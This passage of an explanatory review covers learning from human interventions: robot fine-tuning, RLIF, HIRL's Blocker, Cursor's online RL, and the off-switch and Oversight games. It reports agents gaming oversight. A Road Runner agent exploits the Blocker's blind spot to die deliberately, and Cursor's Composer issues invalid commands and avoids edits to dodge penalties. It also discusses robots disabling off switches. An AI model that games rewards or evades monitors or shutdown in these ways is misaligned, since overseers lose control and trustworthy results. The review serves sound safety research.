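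PVP can make the same mistake. It gives the overridden action a value of −1, but an action one step earlier that led the robot into trouble gets about 0.9, because the best action in the next state is the human's. In π*0.6, the value function counts the steps until success, so a mistake that the operator repairs can look like a short delay even if it would have ruined the attempt without help. Supervised logs make such errors hard to detect. Liu and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning method did poorly on their data, and point out that every attempt in the log eventually succeeded because the operator ensured it.

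A learner can also misassign credit when an attempt fails. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) notes that if the robot drops the box after a good rescue, a simple learner will penalise the operator's steering. It therefore applies the final success or failure only to what the policy does after the last takeover. The robot still imitates the operator's actions, but those actions get no credit or blame for the result. The actions before the takeover get none either, so the final outcome cannot teach the robot to avoid the original mistake.

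*TORL-VLA* (2026) describes a system that does penalise the mistake. A large model with touch sensors in the robot's fingertips proposes half a second of movement at a time, as a chunk of K = 10 commands, and a small policy adjusts them. Two critics, networks that estimate Q values, judge the result. The first is an ordinary one. The second, the intervention-censored critic, learns toward the target

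y = R − c·m + (1 − m) γᴷ Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward earned during the chunk and a′ is the next chunk of commands. The marker m is 1 if the policy controlled most of this chunk and a human controlled most of the next one, and 0 otherwise. The intervention cost c is 1. At the end of an attempt, the last term disappears for both critics.

Suppose the robot jams a latch and the operator takes over. The state at the takeover has a value of 0.8 because the operator nearly always finishes the job. With γ = 0.99, γ¹⁰ is about 0.9, so the ordinary critic's target for the jammed movement is about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The censored critic's target is −1, because m removes the later success and adds the penalty. If the policy would still make that movement, the low target also lowers the values of the chunks before it. This helps when the operator takes a few seconds to notice a mistake.

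The system still trains the small policy to imitate the human's actions during takeovers and the large model's proposals at other times. Training also favours actions that the ordinary critic values more highly and penalises any adjustment that the censored critic rates below the original proposal. RLIF takes the penalty much further by using the intervention signal itself as the reward.

The researchers tested the system on placing a cup in a tight holder, closing a latch and moving an egg, all in one attempt without help. The version with both critics succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts after about two hours of practice on the robot, excluding the time people spent resetting the scene. A strong general model without touch succeeded in 12. The model with touch sensing alone succeeded in 21, so much of the gain came before any intervention. An earlier online learning method, which lacked the censored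 critic and did not use touch in its adjustments, succeeded in 23.

Removing only the censored critic lowered the number of successes in 30 attempts from 30 to 27 on the cup, from 29 to 26 on the latch and from 30 to 28 on the egg. Success fell on all three tasks, but differences of two or three attempts could partly be luck, especially as each version collected its own practice data. In the latch data, 77% of attempts contained at least one handover from policy to human, so there were many opportunities to misplace credit. At those points, the censored critic's average rating was −0.27 for the final policy's actions and −1.00 for the original ones. This shows that the policy learned actions that the critic rates more highly, but the success rate without human help is better evidence that the ratings were correct.

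### When the corrections are poor

The most basic objection to imitating corrections is that they are often bad. An operator may take over in the middle of a movement, with a clumsy joystick and a second to think. HG-DAgger and Sirius copy whatever the operator does. PVP gives a fumbled correction the same +1 as a skilful one, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning.

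One reply is to judge corrections by their outcomes, as HIL-SERL does, so that a correction has little influence unless it leads to reward. But a learner that can depart from corrections whenever they conflict with the reward will also depart from good ones if the reward is wrong. If the reward counts only delivered boxes, for example, the robot may learn to enter the forklift lane even though an operator keeps steering it away.

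Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that both sources are unreliable and use each to correct the other. In their method, a person looks at short recordings of the agent's behaviour and may pick one state and suggest a better action. The learner then minimises

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(aᴸ, a)] − Q(s, aᴸ),

where aᴸ is the suggested action and l is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for all others. In the earlier example, the long route was worth 0.73 and the shortcut 0.81 when collisions were rare. If the person suggests the long route and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.91 − 0.73 = 0.18. It reaches zero only when the long route is worth at least 0.1 more than the shortcut. The learner then alternates between this kind of training and a phase that combines it with ordinary learning from the reward.

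The argument for combining the reward with the person's corrections is that the two are usually wrong in different places. The reward doesn't account for forklifts, which the person notices, while the person may suggest a needlessly slow way of lifting a box, which the reward discourages. In experiments on Atari games and simulated highway driving, Jiang and colleagues found that the combination could overcome several kinds of flaw in the corrections. It doesn't protect against mistakes that both share. The labellers in these experiments also worked from recordings, without the pressure of controlling a moving machine.

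Engineers can also make it easier for people to give good corrections. Peng and colleagues removed the random variation from their policy's actions after people complained that a jittery car was tiring to supervise and hard to correct. When they restored the randomness in a test in the CARLA driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 20%, although people controlled almost twice as many steps. That version also used a different underlying algorithm, so worse corrections may explain only part of the drop.

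None of these replies helps when a person can recognise bad behaviour but cannot do the task. Peng and colleagues give the example of a six-legged robot that needs an exact force at every joint. A supervisor can see that the robot is about to fall and can press stop, but cannot demonstrate a better action for the learner to copy.

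## The view that being stopped should count as a penalty

The third view of interventions requires only that a supervisor can recognise bad behaviour. Each intervention counts as a penalty, which the learner is trained to avoid.

### Blocking and penalising in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues designed an early version of this idea, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), in *Trial without Error* (2017). It is meant for tasks in which a learner must avoid certain mistakes from the start. A person watches every step. If the policy proposes an action the person considers catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the learner gets a penalty in place of the ordinary reward. The log pairs the refused action with the safe action's outcome, so without the penalty the refused action could look harmless.

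A learner may need tens of millions of steps, too many for a person to watch, so Saunders and colleagues logged which actions the person blocked and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. They set it to block some harmless actions so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker then replaced the person permanently.

The researchers tested HIRL on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for the agent to avoid in each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched the first four and a half hours of training with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

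Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the first phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return an agent could earn, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero.

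In Pong, the cause was apparently catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes during normal training, but none when the researchers switched off both learning and random variation in its actions. Once a policy avoids interventions, it no longer receives the penalties that taught it to avoid them, so it may need a permanent safeguard if it keeps learning.

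### Where the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, probably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

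The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. Retraining the Blocker then cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The failure shows a weakness in replacing the supervisor with a classifier, because when the reward favours a forbidden action, the agent's trial and error also becomes a search for the classifier's mistakes.

Human labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

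C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

But ρ rises as the agent improves. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ reached about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a cautious agent would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. A deployed policy is more like the cautious agent, since engineers would not normally deploy one that fails every few minutes.

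### Treating silence as approval

HIRL's penalty applies only to blocked actions. Spencer and colleagues also use the actions that the supervisor lets pass. They assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action good enough, takes over as soon as the robot leaves that region, and steers it back. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a function Q(s, a) that here measures cost, so lower is better. It divides the log into three groups and sets a condition for each:

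- If the supervisor let an action pass, its cost should be at most a threshold B.
- If an action came shortly before a takeover, its cost should be above B.
- If the supervisor took an action during a takeover, it should cost less than any other action in that state.

Each violation adds to the loss in proportion to its size. For example, if B is 0 and the learner gives an accepted action a cost of 0.3, the loss is 0.3. The first two conditions use only the timing of the intervention, while the third trains the learner to imitate the correction.

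HG-DAgger uses only the third condition, and Spencer and colleagues argue that this teaches a robot to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. Suppose the warehouse robot repeatedly turns into the forklift lane, and each time an operator takes over and backs it out. The corrections all start inside the lane, so a robot that copies them learns to back out. But the new data don't show it a better choice at the end of the aisle, so it may keep turning in. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. They also prove that the first two conditions are enough to learn to stay in the acceptable region, as far as the learner's type of policy allows, even if the supervisor has only an emergency stop.

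The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 steps of human control, compared with 311 for EIL. But its final policy weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. The researchers think this is because most of HG-DAgger's data were abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor had accepted. The test covered a single manoeuvre with one human expert. In simulation, with a program as the expert, EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger on both a straight hallway and a turn.

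The researchers also varied how strict the supervisor was in the simulation. The car learned best with a moderately strict supervisor. A very strict one prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave almost no feedback.

### The intervention as the only reward

EIL requires a hand-picked number of steps to blame before each takeover, which was 15 for the model car, or about three metres of driving. Reinforcement learning can estimate how far back the blame should go from the data, because it already passes rewards back to the actions that led to them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses it for this purpose and drops the task reward.

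In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), the last transition before the supervisor takes control gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0. If takeovers follow the actions taken k₁, k₂, … steps from now, the return is therefore

−(γᵏ¹ + γᵏ² + …).

The highest possible return is 0, for a policy that the supervisor never interrupts. Because of the discount, a late takeover lowers the return less than an early one. With γ at 0.9, a takeover now lowers it by 1, and one ten steps later lowers it by about 0.35.

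Suppose a car approaches a junction too fast, and the safety driver slams on the brakes. Imitating the driver would teach the policy to brake hard. In RLIF, if the driver would take over at that speed whatever the car did next, every action available just before the takeover is worth −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping up speed one step earlier is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. Slowing down at that step avoids the takeover and is worth 0. The policy therefore learns to slow down earlier, although the driver never demonstrated this.

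The supervisor may keep control for a few steps, which RLIF stores with a reward of 0. These steps give the learner examples of other actions, but the algorithm doesn't make it copy them. Any off-policy method can learn from the resulting log, and Luo and colleagues used an existing one without changes.

### When RLIF assumes that people intervene

RLIF replaces the assumption that people correct well with an assumption about their timing. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who acts according to one policy, πᵉˣᵖ, but judges the robot by the value function of another, πʳᵉᶠ. The supervisor intervenes with probability β if

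Qʳᵉᶠ(s, πᵉˣᵖ(s)) > Qʳᵉᶠ(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. In words, the supervisor usually steps in when their own action looks better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. In the simulations β is 0.95, so the supervisor misses one bad action in 20 and interrupts one acceptable action in 20.

In the warehouse, the long route was worth 0.73 and the shortcut 0.63. With δ at 0.05, an operator who would take the long route stops the shortcut 95% of the time and the long route 5% of the time. The average reward is −0.95 for the shortcut and −0.05 for the long route, so the operator's occasional mistakes don't change which route looks better.

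Under this model, and if the supervisor's own policy would pass their test, Luo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − Vʳᵉᶠ, V* − Vᵉˣᵖ) + δε / (1 − γ).

Here V* is the value of the best policy, Vʳᵉᶠ is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and Vᵉˣᵖ is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's actions. The learned policy's rate of disagreement with each of the last two policies is the share of states in which it chooses a different action, and ε is the larger rate. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − Vᵉˣᵖ in place of the minimum.

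Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the operator's judgement corresponds to a policy worth 9, and their clumsy steering is worth 6. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1, so the shortfall is at most 2 for RLIF and 5 for DAgger. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller bound on the shortfall doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. Their proof for DAgger also assumes that the policy maximises the intervention reward, which DAgger does not do. The comparison mainly shows how much an operator's good judgement helps when their steering is poor.

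Real supervisors may not follow the model. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that, relative to the best available action, the robot's next action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps.

### RLIF against methods that copy

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with DAgger and HG-DAgger on simulated tasks, using programs of varying skill as supervisors. In the table, the scores for the pen task are success rates in per cent. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

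| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking on two legs | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking on two legs | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

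RLIF's advantage is largest with supervisors who are bad at the task, because the other methods copy what those supervisors do. Imitation can still score higher when the supervisor is good. When the best supervisor for the walking task took over at random for 85% of steps, the imitation method HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

However, the weak supervisors were weak only at acting. In the walking task, they used a value function trained on data from the 110% expert to decide when to intervene. When Luo and colleagues used a value function trained on a 60% expert's data instead, RLIF's score with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 67. With a 10% expert's data, it fell to 34. That is still better than HG-DAgger's 12, but the drop suggests that much of RLIF's success depended on very accurate judgments about when to intervene. Someone who has never mastered a task may not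 be able to judge it that well.

RLIF's log also started with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations of each simulated task, all with a reward of 0, which gave the learner examples of penalty-free behaviour. This may be why random interventions worked so well for hopping, even though their timing contained no information about the task.

The robot experiments used a real person, who took control by touching a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of practice totalling 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The timing of the person's interventions was therefore informative enough for these two short tasks, where each attempt lasted at most five seconds. Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF does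 much worse when interventions carry little information about the task.

With a task reward, a learner can cope with clumsy corrections without relying on when the operator intervenes. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot receives a reward of 10 for finishing the task and a penalty of 0.05 for each step before that, so the learner can discover where the operator's way of doing the task is slow.

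### Why only the start of a takeover counts

If a learner received −1 for every step under human control, with γ at 0.99, a 50-step takeover would lower the discounted return by about 39.5, while a one-step nudge would lower it by 1, even if both corrected the same mistake. The learner would also learn to treat the operator's recovery actions as bad behaviour, because they would be penalised too.

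Most methods of this kind therefore penalise a takeover once, but they place the penalty differently. RLIF puts it on the policy's last action before the takeover. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) put it on the first step under human control, reasoning that the policy is not responsible for the states that follow. The action at that step is the human's, so the penalty lowers the value of the situation and, through it, the value of the actions that led there. A separate imitation term still trains the policy to copy the human from that point.

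HACO, the driving method that preceded PVP, also penalizes only the first step of an intervention, but the penalty depends on how much the policy's action differs from the human's. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) set it to 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two actions, which is 0 if the actions push the controls in the same direction and 2 if they push in opposite directions. They did this because people react late, so the policy may already be steering away from the danger when the driver takes the wheel, and a fixed penalty would punish it for that. A fixed penalty of 1 performed worse in their tests.

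Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, combine takeovers with a task reward. To avoid crediting the policy with the operator's rescue, they end the calculation of the return at the takeover, much as TORL-VLA's censored critic does, and give the policy's last action only a constant penalty. They require this penalty to be lower than

(lowest task reward per step) / (1 − γ).

If the robot loses 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.95, a bad run that never ends has a return of −0.1/0.05 = −2. If the penalty for a takeover were only −1, the robot would do better by being stopped and could learn to provoke a takeover. With a penalty below −2, being stopped is always worse than continuing.

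### Accepting and rejecting code suggestions

The same approach works at a much larger scale in software, where users judge a policy's actions all day. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. A suggestion takes effect only if the programmer presses the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that the company trains the model on these decisions, using a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

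If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. If the reward were −0.25 for a rejection and zero for an acceptance, the best policy would be never to suggest anything. The reward actually in use also takes into account the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

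Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version and collects users' responses, which takes one and a half to two hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

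In EIL, Spencer and colleagues count inaction as approval because a robot acts unless someone stops it. Inaction counts as rejection for a code suggestion, which does nothing unless someone accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who had stepped away from the computer would be recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

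Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

Jackson and colleagues also found two ways Composer could avoid penalties. At first they discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. Training made such commands more common until the researchers counted them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

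## The view that intervention is a choice made by two players

The fourth view of interventions treats supervision as a game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the other does. The agent chooses whether to give the supervisor a chance to intervene, and the supervisor chooses whether to take it. For example, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, which left its users with fewer edits to reject.

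### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a version with a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot only knows how likely each value is. Its aim is to do what is best for the human, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
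- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities. Without the human's help, the robot can therefore get the larger of E[U] and 0. A human who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

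E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the warehouse robot could take the shortcut across the forklift lane. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the shortcut being worth +10 to the operator and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a perfect operator allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deferring is worth 6 more than acting at once because the operator prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

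The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the button at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has good reason to guard against. They consider their result complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's because theirs concerns whether a robot will let people switch it off, while safe interruptibility concerns what the robot learns if they do.

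In this game, a stop is evidence about what the human wants. If the operator is always right, the robot can infer from a stop that the shortcut was worth −20. If the operator makes the wrong choice one time in ten, a stop raises the probability that the shortcut was bad from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Permission lowers it to about 0.05. RLIF gives every takeover the same penalty of −1, but here how much a stop changes the robot's belief depends on how reliable the robot thinks the operator is.

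### What happens when the human makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for any beliefs about U and any rate of human error. In the shortcut example, let f be the probability that the operator stops a good action and m the probability that they allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.3 × m × 20 = 7 − 7f − 6m.

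With both error rates at 10%, deferring is worth 5.7, still far more than acting. Deferring stays better until both rates reach about 46%. An operator who approves everything has f = 0 and m = 1, so deferring is worth 1, the same as acting without asking. If the operator stops everything, deferring is worth 0.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the operator's skill. If the robot is 99% sure the shortcut is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect operator is worth 9.9. The operator can now prevent an expected loss of only 0.2, so deferring is better only if their error rate is below about 2%. A robot that is certain gains nothing from deferring, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake.

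A robot is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident robot would reason the same way about a competent adult, and it would be hardest to correct when its estimate of U was most wrong.

Human errors may also depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who is less likely to make a mistake when more depends on the decision, and who allows an action with probability

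h(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the operator allows the good shortcut 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.4.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's best choice alone is

Δ = σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here h′(U) is how quickly the chance that the human permits the action rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human does not overrule it at random, and the second is what it would lose if the human did. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the real value of the action.

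Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replace the robot's assumed beliefs with ones that a machine-learning model learns from the human's choices. In their running example, a person compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the model estimates which recipes the person likes. The person may pick the recipe they like less when they like two almost equally. Benavoli and colleagues again find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

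Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more about U, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent also might not defer if it does not value learning or is not certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

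This game has no penalty for deferring, so a robot facing a perfect judge has no reason not to ask about every action. If each question took operator time worth c, deferring on the shortcut would be worth 7 − c, and the robot should ask only if c is less than 6. A robot that makes thousands of decisions a day needs to take that time into account.

### The rules of the Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and penalizes both players for supervision. According to a lay summary of the paper, the human will stop giving useful responses if the AI asks too often.

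The game starts with a base policy σ that engineers have already trained and no longer change. In each state s, it proposes an action. The agent then chooses either *play*, which means acting without help, or *ask*, which means deferring to the supervisor. At the same moment, without seeing the agent's choice, the supervisor chooses either *trust* or *oversee*. The two choices determine what happens:

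| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The supervisor decides what runs |

If the agent asks and the supervisor oversees, the supervisor can approve the proposed action, replace it, or shut the system down permanently. Overman and Bayati call this step the oversight operator.

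The supervisor cannot override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. The warehouse operator, who can press the stop button at any time, has more power than the supervisor in this game.

The off-switch game is a special case of the Oversight Game with only one decision, in which the supervisor always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the robot down. The agent in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what the human wants, whereas the agent in the Oversight Game learns from rewards when to ask and never tries to work out the human's preferences.

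Learning changes only the policies that choose between play and ask, and between trust and oversee. These form a wrapper around the base policy, which does not change. If the base policy proposes turning into the forklift lane on the first day, it will still propose this after a year of corrections, and the agent will have learned only to ask before turning. The wrapper learns when the robot needs help, whereas the other three views concern how a robot should learn its task.

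### Potential games and the local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati obtain a guarantee, for Markov potential games, that an agent will not gain independence at its supervisor's expense. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defined this class of games. In such a game, whenever one player changes policy and the other does not, the change in that player's expected return equals the change in a function Φ, called the potential, which is the same for both players. (Φ is unrelated to the intervention strategy φ.)

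It follows that each player's return has two parts. If πᴬ is the agent's policy and πᴴ is the human supervisor's, then

Vᴬ = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Dᴬ(πᴴ),

Vᴴ = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Dᴴ(πᴬ).

The term Dᴬ depends only on what the supervisor does, so the agent cannot change it. The agent can change Dᴴ, but the supervisor cannot. An agent could therefore increase its own return by raising Φ, but leave the supervisor worse off by lowering Dᴴ by a larger amount.

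The ask-burden assumption rules this out. It requires that Dᴴ does not fall when the agent switches from ask to play in any one state:

Dᴴ(play in s) ≥ Dᴴ(ask in s).

The assumption is that the supervisor gets no separate benefit from being asked. This could be false for an operator who is paid per question, or for a trainee who learns from answering.

Under these two conditions, if switching from ask to play in one state does not lower the agent's return, it does not lower the supervisor's return either. This is the local alignment theorem, and its proof compares ask and play while the supervisor's policy stays the same.

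1. The agent's return does not fall, so Vᴬ(play) − Vᴬ(ask) ≥ 0.
2. Dᴬ depends only on the supervisor's policy, which has not changed, so it cancels out. This leaves Φ(play) − Φ(ask) ≥ 0.
3. The change in the supervisor's return is [Φ(play) − Φ(ask)] + [Dᴴ(play) − Dᴴ(ask)]. The first bracket is at least 0 by step 2, and the second is at least 0 by the ask-burden assumption.

Under the ask-burden assumption, if the agent gains 3 by playing, the supervisor gains at least 3. Without it, Dᴴ might fall by 5, and the supervisor would lose 2.

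Overman and Bayati extend the result to a series of such changes. If the agent stops asking in one state after another, and no change lowers its own return, the supervisor's return never falls. This requires the supervisor's policy to stay the same throughout, but a real operator would probably adjust as the agent asked less.

The main difficulty is meeting the theorem's conditions. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial because whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also describe an arrangement with separate rewards, in which the supervisor can correct the system only by shutting it down, and questions reduce only the supervisor's reward. This requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the supervisor as to the agent, which excludes the most worrying case, where an agent gains from a dangerous shortcut its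 supervisor would rather avoid.

### A reward that both players share

For their main results and experiments, Overman and Bayati give both players the reward

R = −λv − cₐx − cₒy.

Here v is 1 if an unsafe action runs, x is 1 if the agent asks, and y is 1 if the supervisor oversees; otherwise each is 0. λ is a large penalty for unsafe actions, and cₐ and cₒ are small penalties for asking and overseeing. Unlike Composer, the agent loses reward for each question, but far less than for an unsafe action. This reward trains the agent to seek interventions when the danger justifies the penalty, whereas RLIF trains a policy to avoid them.

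The second theorem concerns safe joint policies, meaning pairs of policies under which no unsafe action ever runs. If at least one such pair exists, the pair with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing is stable in the limited sense that neither player can lower that total by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe. This follows almost directly from the definitions. With no violations, the shared return is minus the total penalty, so a player who could improve the return while keeping the pair safe would have found a safe pair with a lower penalty. The theorem does not show that the players will learn this pair.

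The agent does not need a strict ban on unsafe policies if the penalty is high enough. Suppose that every unsafe pair of policies has at least a probability η of causing a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the pair with the highest possible return is safe if

λ > (cₐ + cₒ) / ((1 − γ)η).

With costs of 0.1 each, γ at 0.99 and η at 0.5, the penalty λ has to exceed 40, and lowering η to 0.1 raises that threshold to 200. The proof applies the full penalty to every violation, but discounting shrinks the penalty for later violations, so dangers far in the future may require an even larger λ.

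The third theorem limits how much supervision can harm the original task. If each correction lowers the expected task return by at most ε compared with following the base policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 5, which allows for a correction at every step. If corrections affected only 28% of steps, weighted by the discount, the same reasoning would give a bound of 1.4. The theorem covers shutdowns only where stopping is nearly as good for the task as continuing, which is rarely true when a robot is halfway through a delivery.

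One advantage of the shared reward is that nobody needs to know what reward the base policy was trained on, but someone must define which actions are unsafe in each state. If this definition leaves out the forklift lane, neither player has a reason to ask or oversee there, and a supervisor who does so only lowers the shared reward. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that something is wrong, but here it cannot correct the definition of safety. The view that learning should ignore interventions has the same weakness.

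### When the players' rewards differ

An operator and a company that trains robots may value things differently, so Overman and Bayati also prove weaker guarantees. Suppose the two players' returns never differ by more than δ. If the agent gains more than 2δ by switching from ask to play, the supervisor must gain too. For example, if δ is 1 and the agent gains 3, the supervisor gains at least 1. If the agent gains only 1.5, the supervisor isn't guaranteed to gain.

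The second guarantee applies when each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part no larger than κ in either direction. If the agent does not lose by switching from ask to play in one state, the supervisor loses at most

4κ / (1 − γ).

Each return can differ from the shared return by at most κ/(1 − γ). The proof uses this limit four times, once for each player before the change and once for each player after it.

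This bound can be too loose to be useful. With κ at only 0.1 and γ at 0.99, it allows the supervisor to lose up to 40. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, κ is 0.5, so the bound is 200, four times the penalty for a violation. The agents in that experiment learned to avoid violations anyway, but the bound doesn't explain why.

### A grid world with lava

The first experiment used Lavaland, a simulated grid of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained a base policy to reach a goal along dirt corridors, then froze it and placed lava across the corridors at three points on its usual route.

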